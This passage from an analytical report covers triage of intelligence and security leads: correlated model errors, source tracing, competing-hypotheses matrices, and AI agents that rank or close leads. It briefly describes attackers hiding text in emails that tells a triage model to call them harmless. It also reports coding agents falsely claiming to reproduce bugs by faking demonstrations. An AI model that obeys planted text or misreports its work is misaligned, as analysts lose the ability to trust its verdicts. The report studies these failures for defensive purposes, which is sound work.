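independent ones. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.3. Three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the human figure comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since forecasters who all think an event unlikely will all be wrong in the same direction if it happens.

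The comparison with random choice can exaggerate the problem too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for this with 38 models and ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. The remaining excess was fairly small, from about 17% of the maximum possible among the most similar pairs to about 9% among the least similar. But their correction counts agreement on a wrong answer that attracts most models as expected. Such errors are the most dangerous for an analyst, because another model is unlikely to expose them.

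Researchers measured the similarity of two models' texts by how well a file-compression program could shrink them together, since texts that share patterns compress better. Pairs whose answers differed in meaning failed together about as often as pairs whose answers were close in meaning, so a team can't pick independent models by choosing ones that seem to say different things. Even the compression measure predicted shared failures only modestly, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning.

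All of these tests offered a fixed set of answers or required a number, whereas a false lead can contain almost any claim. In Spracklen's study, about four in five of the invented package names came from just one of the 16 models. Two models are therefore less likely to invent the same odd detail than to share a common misconception. If both outputs state that a shipment left from pier 9 at 4.15 a.m., the models probably drew on the same page, and the analyst should find it.

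AI systems also summarise each other's summaries. A model might summarise a forum post for a news site, a second might summarise the news article, and a third might put the result in an analyst's feed. The analyst then sees three pages with different dates that all derive from one post. Errors accumulate at each step, as in the example of the translated forum post. Within an afternoon, these summaries may also drop qualifiers such as "possibly", much as officials did with Curveball's claims over two years.

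### Tracing and merging reports

Tucker recommends that the analyst first ask whether the reports agree so closely that a common origin is needed to explain it, then how the information travelled, and only then what the origin was. If the information traces back to a single person who claims to speak for many informants, the analyst should ask for evidence that the informants exist.

Shared mistakes are especially useful for tracing reports to a common origin. Two independent witnesses may both name the right street, but they are unlikely to misspell it the same way. Scholars have long used shared copying errors to work out which medieval manuscripts descend from which. A chatbot will change the wording of a rumour, so software that looks for matching sentences may miss a copy. It should compare names, numbers, dates and errors instead. Contradictions suggest that reports are independent,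 because people who have copied from each other tend to agree, although a careful fabricator may add a few on purpose.

Take the warehouse that may hold stolen explosives. Suppose the police have four reports about it.

| Report | What it says | How the sender knows | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock informant | Crates of explosives reached Unit 4 on Sunday | Saw the crates | A |
| Post on a local forum | Explosives arrived on Sunday at a unit rented by "Hargreves" | Heard it at the docks | Probably A |
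| Web tip written with a chatbot | Forty crates of explosives, rented by "Hargreves" | Doesn't say | The forum post |
| Delivery driver | Crates marked as fireworks reached Unit 4 on Thursday | Was delivering next door | B |

The tenant's name is Hargreaves, so the web tip almost certainly came from the forum post. The "forty crates" appear nowhere else, and the chatbot may have added them. The four reports the police have probably come from only two origins. The claim could receive the Admiralty Code's top grade of 1 only if the driver's account independently confirmed the informant's.

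The driver confirms that crates arrived, but not that they held explosives. If software merged the four reports into one paragraph about explosives at Unit 4, it would delete the word "fireworks", the most useful detail in the set. Merging should put the reports into one case so that only one analyst checks them, but keep every original readable and list the points on which they differ. Later senders may also have something to add, like the people who reported the same Linux bugs.

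### Keeping a conflict visible

The driver, who said the delivery came on Thursday, and the informant, who said Sunday, may both be right if there were two deliveries. An analyst should test explanations like this before deciding that somebody is wrong, and should record when each person saw something as well as when they reported it. The analyst should also give the disagreement its own entry in the file, because some of the Ariane analysts read two articles that disagreed and never noticed.

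In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the trailers took. The analysts on the case set this conflict aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible, and they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. A written record of the conflict might have looked like this.

| Entry | Content |
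|---|---|
| The conflict | Curveball says that trailers used this path, but photographs show a wall across it |
| Possible explanations | He made the story up, he misremembers the site, or the wall is temporary |
| How to settle it | Compare photographs from other dates, and have the German officers ask him to draw the site |
| Effect for now | Divide the odds that his story is true by ten |
| Review | When new photographs or interviews arrive |

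The factor of ten is an invented figure for how much less likely the wall would be if his story were true than if it were false. Using it means the analyst can't accept the convenient explanation without lowering the odds that the story is true. If the analyst thought his story 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1), the wall would reduce the odds to 0.4 to 1, or about 29%. A photograph from another year might have raised the figure again or lowered it further. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall.

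Sometimes accounts conflict over what the source originally said. According to the WMD Commission, Curveball claimed to have been at a production run in 1998 when an accident killed 12 people. But German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, 2005). Translation and retelling may have exaggerated the claim, Curveball may have told different stories at different times, or the officials may have wanted to distance themselves from a scandal. Only the original interview records could settle this, which is a good reason to keep originals.

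Recording the odds also makes a report easy to withdraw. If three independent reports have raised the probability of a claim to 56% and one turns out to be fabricated, the analyst divides the odds by five, which returns the probability to 20%. The analyst can do this only if the file shows which reports went into the estimate. In 2005 the US agencies still had no electronic system that tracked the sources behind their finished papers.

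### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

When a conflict is serious enough to justify an hour or more, many agencies teach analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop people from settling on a favourite explanation and collecting support for it. The current version has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, only one of which can be true.
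2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix and mark each item of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, or as irrelevant to it.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to separate the explanations, and add or combine explanations where necessary.
5. Count the inconsistent marks for each explanation. The one with the fewest is the tentative favourite.
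6. Check whether the result would change if an important item were wrong.
7. Report how likely each explanation is and why the others did worse.
8. List future events that would support the conclusion or count against it.

Step 5 ignores consistent evidence because it often fits several explanations equally well. Here is a matrix for the warehouse, with C for consistent and I for inconsistent.

| Evidence | Stolen explosives | Licensed fireworks | Unlicensed fireworks | No crates |
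|---|---|---|---|---|
| The informant saw crates arrive | C | C | C | I |
| The driver saw crates marked as fireworks | C | C | C | I |
| The council has no fireworks licence for the unit | C | I | C | C |
| A quarry lost explosives last month | C | C | C | C |
| **Inconsistent marks** | **0** | **1** | **0** | **2** |

The missing licence may prompt the analyst to add unlicensed fireworks, an explanation nobody had reported. The quarry theft fits every column, so the analyst removes it at step 4. Without the matrix, the analyst could easily have treated it as support for the explosives theory. But the matrix leaves a tie between stolen explosives and unlicensed fireworks, and it doesn't account for one probably being much more common than the other. The result also depends on merging duplicates first. If the analyst gave the forum post and the web tip their own rows, "No crates" would have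 four marks against it instead of two.

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who averaged 14 months' experience. They randomly chose 25 to receive a half-day of ACH training and told them to use the method. The other 25 could work as they liked. Everyone had to decide which of four fictional tribes a prisoner belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts, such as how many of its members spoke a certain language.

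The training made almost no difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the right tribe, and so did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Both groups did only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing. ACH users were more likely to consider which facts were useful (20 against 8) and to test how sensitive their conclusions were (15 against 1), but much less likely to use the population shares (3 against 13).

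The task's figures show why ACH worked poorly. In the next table, a fact counts as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half of the tribe's members match the prisoner on it. The last two columns give each tribe's probability calculated from all the facts, first without and then with the population shares.

| Tribe | Share of population | Inconsistent facts | Chance, ignoring population | Correct chance |
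|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 5 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 5 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 7 | 15% | 31% |

By this count, three tribes tie for first place and the second most likely tribe comes last. An analyst who weighed every fact perfectly but ignored the population would choose Acanda, the least likely. In the experiment, 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked some tribes as tied, compared with 3 of the 16 others who ranked all the tribes. Ignoring the base rate is a serious weakness in triage, because most leads are false and a method that ignores it will tend to overrate them.

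The analysts also didn't follow the method closely. Only five of the 25 counted inconsistent evidence alone, as step 5 requires, while 19 combined it with consistent evidence. The results therefore show how ACH works when newly trained people use it, which is probably what a manager needs to know, but not how it would work for experts. The task also didn't give anyone a favourite theory to defend, so it couldn't test whether ACH solves the problem Heuer wanted to solve. An earlier study of 24 people by Paul Lehner and colleagues did test this, and found that ACH reduced the bias among people without analytic experience but not among experienced analysts.

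David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published another paper in 2018, which found that ACH users judged the usefulness of the facts better but that the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. It reports a questionnaire that the same 50 analysts filled in after the same task, so the two papers provide evidence from only one experiment.

In separate research, Martha Whitesmith tested ACH as the British government taught it. Using an intelligence scenario, she looked at whether people were swayed by the order in which they read the evidence or favoured evidence for what they already believed. ACH didn't significantly reduce the share of people who showed either bias. In 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared ACH with a method based on probabilities, and neither made people more accurate or better at handling overlapping evidence.

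Defenders of ACH reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. Heuer argued that a matrix helps colleagues see exactly where they disagree and makes the argument less personal. Supervisors can also audit it. This is plausible, but Dhami and colleagues found that nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. A supervisor who read those matrices would have learned little about how the analysts had decided, but could have questioned the mismatch. A matrix wouldn't necessarily have prevented the Curveball analysts' mistake either. They believed that Iraq was hiding its laboratories, so they could have marked the wall as consistent with his story.

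ACH is probably most useful for recording a few important disputes, with a row added for how common each explanation is. A team that makes 216 checks a day can't use it on every one because it takes far too long.

### Pooling several analysts' judgments

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by combining the analysts' answers than by training them. Many analysts had given probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. If someone gives four tribes probabilities of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the total is 140%, and one simple correction is to divide each figure by 1.4. The researchers used a statistical method to make each analyst's figures consistent and then averaged across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

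Averaging works because one person's overestimate tends to cancel out another's underestimate. It therefore works best if people write down their figures before they talk and don't all start from the same chatbot's draft. Five analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8 independent analysts, while five models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only 1.2 independent models.

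Pooling takes little time, so a team could use it on any lead that two or three people have read. But the analysts in the experiment all had the same 12 true facts, so averaging only had to correct their different mistakes in reasoning. It couldn't have corrected a false claim that they all believed. If 50 analysts had all relied on Curveball's reports, averaging their judgments would have produced a stable but wrong answer.

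## Letting an AI rank, check or close leads

A team that can't read every lead may let an AI system rank leads, attach a verdict with reasons to each one, or close leads without a person seeing them. If it ranks a real lead too low, an analyst can still find it in a spare hour or when a second report on the same subject arrives. If it attaches a wrong verdict, the analyst still has the evidence but may not examine it closely enough. If it closes a real lead, the team will probably discover the mistake only by reviewing closed leads or after the harm has happened.

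The SANS Institute, a training organisation, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026. They were comfortable letting AI classify threats or prioritise software flaws, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that a threat was real, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. Two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times. These answers don't give an error rate, because that would require knowing how often respondents used AI guidance.

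### Microsoft's phishing trial

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and most of the reported emails turn out to be harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these reports and closes the ones it labels harmless. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025).

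The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. The agent labelled all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors for the analysts to catch. He changed the verdict on a malicious email to "harmless" and attached an explanation that the agent had written for a similar harmless one. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 message the explanation for a genuine one. He created false alarms in much the same way.

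Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent's verdict was wrong on one malicious email and one harmless one. Bono randomly divided the analysts into three groups:

- The 52 controls saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The 59 "Blind" analysts saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, but didn't know that an agent had ordered them.
- The 56 "Aware" analysts saw the same order, along with the agent's verdicts and explanations. A notice told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.

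Bono paid the analysts according to their speed and accuracy. They scored four points for each malicious email they identified and one point for each harmless one.

Everyone worked through all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what would have happened if the Aware analysts had seen only the flagged emails and the agent had closed the rest. They would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the controls. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails labelled harmless, and 17% from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations.

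The figure of 6.5 assumes that about 12% of emails are malicious and that the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, the figure falls to 3.1, which is still a large gain. Microsoft measured the agent's accuracy at close to 80% on large samples, so it may miss about one malicious email in five.

With an agent that accurate, the analysts and agent together had a precision of 88%, compared with 42% for the controls. Their recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the controls. After Bono adjusted for experience, the drop in recall was only about four percentage points and wasn't statistically significant. But with just over 50 people in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect a real drop of that size.

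The next table shows how the analysts responded to each kind of verdict. The controls judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

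Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. The Aware analysts also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9 for the controls. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but its totals only make sense in minutes.) The evidence supports Bono's conclusion that they weren't accepting the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious without checking them.

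The last row suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking, but some of those analysts may have been acting sensibly. They had been told, correctly, that 5% of the harmless verdicts were wrong. Under the trial's scoring, calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if the chance that it was malicious was above 20%. To raise that chance from 5% to 20%, the evidence in the email has to multiply the odds by almost five. An analyst who saw a weak sign of an attack and still agreed with the agent could therefore have been maximising their score.

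### Should people skip what the agent clears?

Having analysts review emails that the agent has labelled harmless can catch many attacks, although Bono argues that people gain little from it because they will usually agree with the agent. The Aware analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would have caught any if it had closed those emails. Seeing the verdict did make their review less effective, since the controls caught 83%.

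Reviewing these emails also produces false alarms, so whether to do it depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. In the trial, the agent labelled 20 emails in each queue harmless, and 19 of them were. Suppose a team scores one point for each harmless email it leaves alone and *w* points for each attack it catches.

| Who reviews the 20 emails | Harmless emails left alone | Attacks caught | Score if *w* = 4 | Score if *w* = 100 |
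|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 16.3 | 0.54 | 18.5 | 70 |
| Analysts who don't see it | 12.4 | 0.83 | 15.7 | 95 |

At *w* = 4, the trial's scoring, closing the emails is the best choice even before counting the time saved. Once an attack is worth more than about five points, reviewing them with the verdict visible is better. Above about 14 points, hiding the verdict is best. In the earlier example of a bomb threat at a railway station, missing a real bomb was 100 times as harmful as a needless evacuation. Bono's conclusion may therefore suit routine phishing reports but be badly wrong for threats to life.

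At the Aware group's pace, reviewing the 20 cleared emails takes about 37 minutes and catches about half an attack on average, or one attack for every 70 minutes of work. Reviewing the flagged emails catches one about every four minutes, so analysts should start with those. A manager then has to decide whether catching another attack is worth 70 minutes of an analyst's time.

Finding the real leads among the rejected ones takes much more work when real leads are rarer. The invented team's 5% filter rejects 1,883 leads a day, of which two are real. Checking all of them at 20 minutes each would take 628 hours. The team has to leave most of them unread regardless of the evidence on automation bias, but it can keep them searchable instead of marking them as resolved.

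Bono invented the agent's mistakes, so it is hard to know how well people would catch real ones. The controls missed 17% of the wrongly cleared attacks and 18% of the other malicious emails, so the invented mistakes seem to have been about as hard to spot as the other attacks. Real mistakes probably occur more often on unusual or well-disguised emails, which people may also misjudge. If so, the trial overstates how much human review would catch.

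The trial also covered only one queue of 25 emails, and the senders had no chance to adapt to the agent. In live use, attackers can notice which emails get through and send more like them. They can also hide text in an email that tells the model to call it harmless. If the agent closes these emails, the team won't notice its error rate rising unless someone checks a random sample of closed emails.

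### When explanations add errors or reading

An agent's verdict usually comes with an explanation, which saves time only if the analyst can rely on it. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written summaries with 18 security analysts at Google. They had a model summarise 50 real incidents, such as malware infections and stolen passwords, from the investigators' notes. The analysts compared these summaries with those people had written at the time.

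In 211 comparisons, analysts preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They said that the AI summary contained factual errors in 42% of cases, compared with 4% for the human summary, and omitted important details in 35%. Some of the AI's mistakes could easily mislead someone doing triage. One summary implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another didn't mention that nobody appeared to have used an exposed key. But in 41% of comparisons, the AI summary included useful details that the human one lacked.

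Summaries that analysts wrote by editing an AI draft did much better. Two other analysts preferred them to the original human summaries in 77% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 11%. This comparison favours the AI, though, because people wrote the originals during ordinary work, while the analysts who edited AI drafts knew they were in a study. Kramer and colleagues also had analysts write some new summaries without AI, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the two judges didn't see those. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

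The study used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now well out of date. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would save analysts time only if they also checked less. One analyst in the study said that when the AI made things up, the fact-checking made fixing its summary slower than starting again.

An AI system can also give analysts so much accurate material that they can't use it all. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026) studied financial analysts, who publish reports on companies and forecast their earnings. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added an AI research tool to its platform at no extra charge. Xue and colleagues compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch, using 46,853 observations from 2022 to 2024.

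After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis than would have been expected without it. They also came out sooner after companies announced their earnings. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The decline was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline.

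Xue and colleagues then trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the information in the same reports, along with company data and recent forecasts. The model's accuracy didn't fall after the launch, which suggests that the information was no worse than before and that busy analysts had trouble absorbing it, like the handicappers who gained nothing from having 40 facts about a horse instead of five.

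The evidence is indirect, because Xue and colleagues could see whether a report cited FactSet but not whether its author had used the AI tool. The share of reports citing FactSet roughly doubled, to nearly half, so the later group included people who had chosen to start using FactSet. If the explanation is right, an overloaded triage team should be wary of an agent that attaches a page of background to every lead. A link to the photograph and a note of the one fact that conflicts with the claim may be more useful.

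### Agents that test a lead first

An agent can test a lead instead of writing an opinion about it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a bug report may sway a model asked to judge it. In software, an agent can avoid relying on the report by running the program and trying to trigger the bug.

In *AnyPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks bug reports in three stages. One agent checks the report's factual claims against the code. If the report passes, another agent writes a demonstration of the bug, runs it and saves the output. A separate agent then reruns the demonstration in a clean environment, without seeing the previous agent's reasoning, and decides whether it shows the bug. A person sees only the reports that pass.

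Zhao and colleagues used AnyPoC on about 2,700 AI-generated bug reports for 12 large programs, including Firefox and Chromium. Most of the reports were wrong or duplicates. With the system's help, three researchers narrowed them down to 121 new bugs, and developers have confirmed 108 of these.

They also compared AnyPoC with ordinary coding agents on reports they knew to be true or false. AnyPoC had already rejected half of the false reports, which gave it an advantage. The next table therefore covers only the 48 true and 48 false reports that other people had filed with the projects. Each AnyPoC row uses the same underlying model as the ordinary agent above it.

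| System | False reports rejected | True reports with a valid demonstration | True reports with a faulty demonstration | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 17 | 29 | 2 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 40 | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Codex | 8 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 47 | 26 | 1 | 21 |

The ordinary agents almost always claimed to have reproduced the bug, even when there wasn't one. Some wrote a small program that imitated the bug without using the real software. AnyPoC rejected most of the false reports, but it also rejected 40% to 44% of the true ones. A team that let AnyPoC close every report it couldn't reproduce would lose those true reports, whereas using it only to move demonstrated bugs to the front of the queue would just delay them.

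A failed test doesn't prove that a bug is absent, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The agent may lack the right hardware or stop too early. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that marks a suspected bug "unconfirmed" after a set number of failed attempts and doesn't report it. This is reasonable when the tool itself flagged the bug, since the developers are no worse off than if they hadn't run it. Dismissing a person's report this way is riskier, because that person may have seen the bug happen. The system in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* instead lists the conditions it couldn't resolve, so a reader knows what is left to check.

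A yes-or-no verdict can also discard useful information. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which compares agents that filter security alerts, notes that an agent may correctly reject the stated reason for an alert while finding a different real flaw in the same code. Similarly, if a lead claims that the crates in the warehouse hold stolen explosives, an agent could correctly reject the claim and close the lead even though the crates hold unlicensed fireworks.

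Verifying agents are least reliable when they share the finder's mistaken assumptions, which is common because models' errors are correlated. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with more than 80 agents. Ten reviewing agents all confirmed a flaw that would have let an attacker decrypt messages by studying how the software responded to altered versions of them. Another agent that hadn't seen the earlier discussion compiled the software and ran three tests. The responses that were supposed to differ were identical, so the flaw didn't exist. The reviewers had all wrongly assumed the same thing about what happens when a message is decrypted with the wrong key.

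The agents also made the opposite mistake, unanimously rejecting a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that an attacker couldn't plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent with a different task found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it. The flaw later received an entry in the public CVE catalogue.

Agarwal responded by assigning some agents to disprove each claim without seeing the finder's reasoning, and by adding a model from another company. That model rejected about five candidates that had passed the earlier reviews, roughly 3% of all rejections. Agarwal also required a real test before reporting a security flaw. Tests can mislead too, as when one demonstration detected a value it had calculated itself instead of a leak from the software. Agarwal ran the project alone and didn't measure how many real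 flaws the agents rejected or how much each safeguard contributed, so these cases show how verification can fail but not how often.

An agent checking intelligence leads can test some facts, such as whether a photograph had appeared online years earlier, but it can't test a person's intentions. If no test is available for a claim, having ten agents review it adds no evidence, because they all read the same text. The agent should report each test and its result separately from its opinion, so that the analyst can see when it ran no test.

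### What intelligence agencies have said

Intelligence agencies have said publicly that they use AI to prioritize what people review, but have released little about how well it works. NGA's Maven system points analysts to activity in satellite images. The Justice Department's public inventory of AI uses describes an FBI algorithm that scores tips from the public so people review the most urgent ones first.

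The CIA plans to leave important decisions to humans. But closing a weak lead doesn't seem important at the time, so an agency could follow this principle and still let an AI close thousands of them. A clearer policy would specify which kinds of leads, if any, an AI may close and who can reopen them.

AI has also screened documents for release. In June 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said AI tools had scanned files on the Kennedy assassination for material that should stay secret, far faster than people could have read every page. She didn't give an error rate. A screening mistake can come to light after publication, but a wrongly closed tip stays in the agency's files.

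US overseers have mostly addressed AI in general rather than its use in triage. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI can't always tell whether commercial software contains AI, because vendors don't always disclose it. An agency could therefore be using a model to rank leads without knowing it. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep it under human oversight, but its memo doesn't cover national security systems.

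People may also check an AI's output only briefly. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about an AI system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking sources and that analysts had to verify each target independently.

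No public experiment seems to have randomly assigned working intelligence analysts to triage leads with or without an AI's verdict. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes fairly close by comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belongs to their own country or an adversary. They then see advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and can change their answer. The advice varies in accuracy and in how confident it sounds. Recording both answers lets researchers count how often bad advice turns a right answer into a wrong one, which wasn't possible in the Microsoft trial. But the participants aren't intelligence analysts, and real leads rarely come with three agreed features to check.

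A 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues provides better evidence about experienced professionals. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced group gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the rating they saw was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell further, from 80% to 20%.

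### Ways of showing AI advice

One way to reduce automation bias is to have analysts record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with members of the public, who solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but worse one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. In the main experiment, some of the 316 participants worked with countdown timers on the screen.

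| Condition | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

"Bad advice" includes recommending acceptable but worse medicines. Without a timer, seeing the advice first made no significant difference. With a timer, people who saw the advice first followed bad advice much more often, but they also worked faster and scored about as well overall. People with a timer and no AI scored only 51% in 44 seconds, so even imperfect advice helped a lot.

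Judging first took about a third longer under time pressure. If it slowed 20-minute checks by the same proportion, the invented team would complete about 161 a day instead of 216. That is probably too slow for every lead, but a team could reserve the method for leads where a miss would do great harm. It seems especially suitable for serious leads that the AI has labelled harmless, since those verdicts misled analysts most in the Microsoft trial.

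Some people consistently relied on the AI more than others, and Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would rely on it heavily in the second. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, judging before seeing the AI's answer raised the average score of these heavy users from 55% to 70% but made little difference to the others. A team could therefore require this step only of analysts who often accept wrong AI verdicts, though it would need enough verdicts known to be wrong to identify those analysts fairly. In another experiment, people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed. If analysts do the same, habits they form during a flood of leads could persist after it ends.

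Another option is for the agent to show the evidence without a verdict. For a suspicious email, it might display the sender's real address and the site that a link opens, and leave the conclusion to the analyst. In 2022, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina found that people making choices about nutrition learned more from an AI's explanation alone than from an explanation with a recommendation, so withholding the verdict could help train new analysts. However, the agent still selects the evidence, and its selection can imply a verdict. The AI summaries at Google also omitted many important details, so analysts need an easy way to open the original.

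A team can also require analysts to write down why they agree with the AI. The closest evidence is a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer mistakes from trusting the aid too much. Writing down a reason would create some of the same pressure. It would also give supervisors a record of the analyst's reasoning, which the FBI lacked after the January 2018 call about Nikolas Cruz.

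If the form asks for a reason, a busy analyst can copy the agent's explanation or ask a chatbot to reword it. The form should instead ask for one fact from the original material that the agent's explanation doesn't mention. For the warehouse, "the driver saw crates marked as fireworks" would be enough. Finding a fact like that takes a minute or two, but the analyst has to open the driver's report.

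## Auditing discarded leads and running the whole workflow

On an ordinary day, the invented team's filter discards 1,883 leads, two of which are real, and nobody opens them. After checking the 117 flagged leads, the team has 99 checks left. It can use them for an audit sample, a random selection of discarded leads that analysts check in full to estimate what the filter missed.

Checking the flagged leads more carefully can't replace auditing the discarded ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that results from the items a filter passes can't put any useful limit on what it missed. For example, a filter that discards two real leads a day could pass the same 117 leads as one that discards 200.

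### What an audit sample can show

The team will find a real lead in the 99 checks about once every nine or ten days. On the other days the sample will contain none, which is weak evidence that the filter works. The 3/*n* limit for rare leads applies here too. If the team checks 300 of 10,000 discarded leads and none is real, the upper limit is still 1%, so up to about 100 real leads may remain.

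Even if only 1% of discarded leads are real, the filter could be missing about half of all real leads. It discards 10,000 leads in just over five days and passes about 96 real ones in that time. If 1% of the discards were real, it would also have discarded 100 real leads, and its recall would be only 49%. But 1% is the upper limit, not an estimate, and in this example the discard pile contains about 11 real leads.

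To rule out ten or more missed leads among the 10,000, the team would have to check about 2,600 and find none, which would take 26 days. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any method needing far fewer checks must assume something about where the missed leads are.

Pooling the results over time makes the estimate more precise, but slowly. In 30 days the team makes 2,970 audit checks and finds about three real leads. The best estimate is then 1.9 missed leads a day, or a recall of 90%, with a 95% range for recall of 76% to 98%. Ten finds in 100 days would narrow that range to between 84% and 95%, but the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

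Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents have the same problem, and they call the share of relevant documents among the unreviewed ones "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. For the invented team, two percentage points of a day's discards is 38 leads, nearly twice the number of real leads it receives in a day. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may expose a major failure but can't guarantee success.

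Drug-safety researchers apply the 3/*n* rule to side effects that nobody saw in a trial, including within subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A triage team can apply the rule to each type of lead, but the limits will be much wider because the sample contains fewer leads of each type.

A team can also mislead itself by repeating the audit until a sample comes back empty. In legal review, a common practice is to sample the unreviewed documents, retrain the software if any are relevant, and stop at the first empty sample. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes people more likely to stop when chance has made the software look better than it is. A filter that missed half of the invented team's real leads would still produce an empty sample of 99 on about six days in ten,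 and at least one empty sample in three days 93% of the time. The manager should therefore finalize the filter and the audit rule before anyone checks the sample, and count every sample, including those that contain real leads.

### Finding more of the missed leads

The team can learn more from the same 99 checks by checking a larger share of the borderline leads. Suppose that 283 of the 1,883 discarded leads scored just below the filter's threshold, and that these contain, on average, 1.6 of the two real ones. The team could check 49 of these borderline leads and 50 of the other 1,600. It would find a real lead every three or four days, and about 17 days of checks would give as precise an estimate as 30 days of purely random checks.

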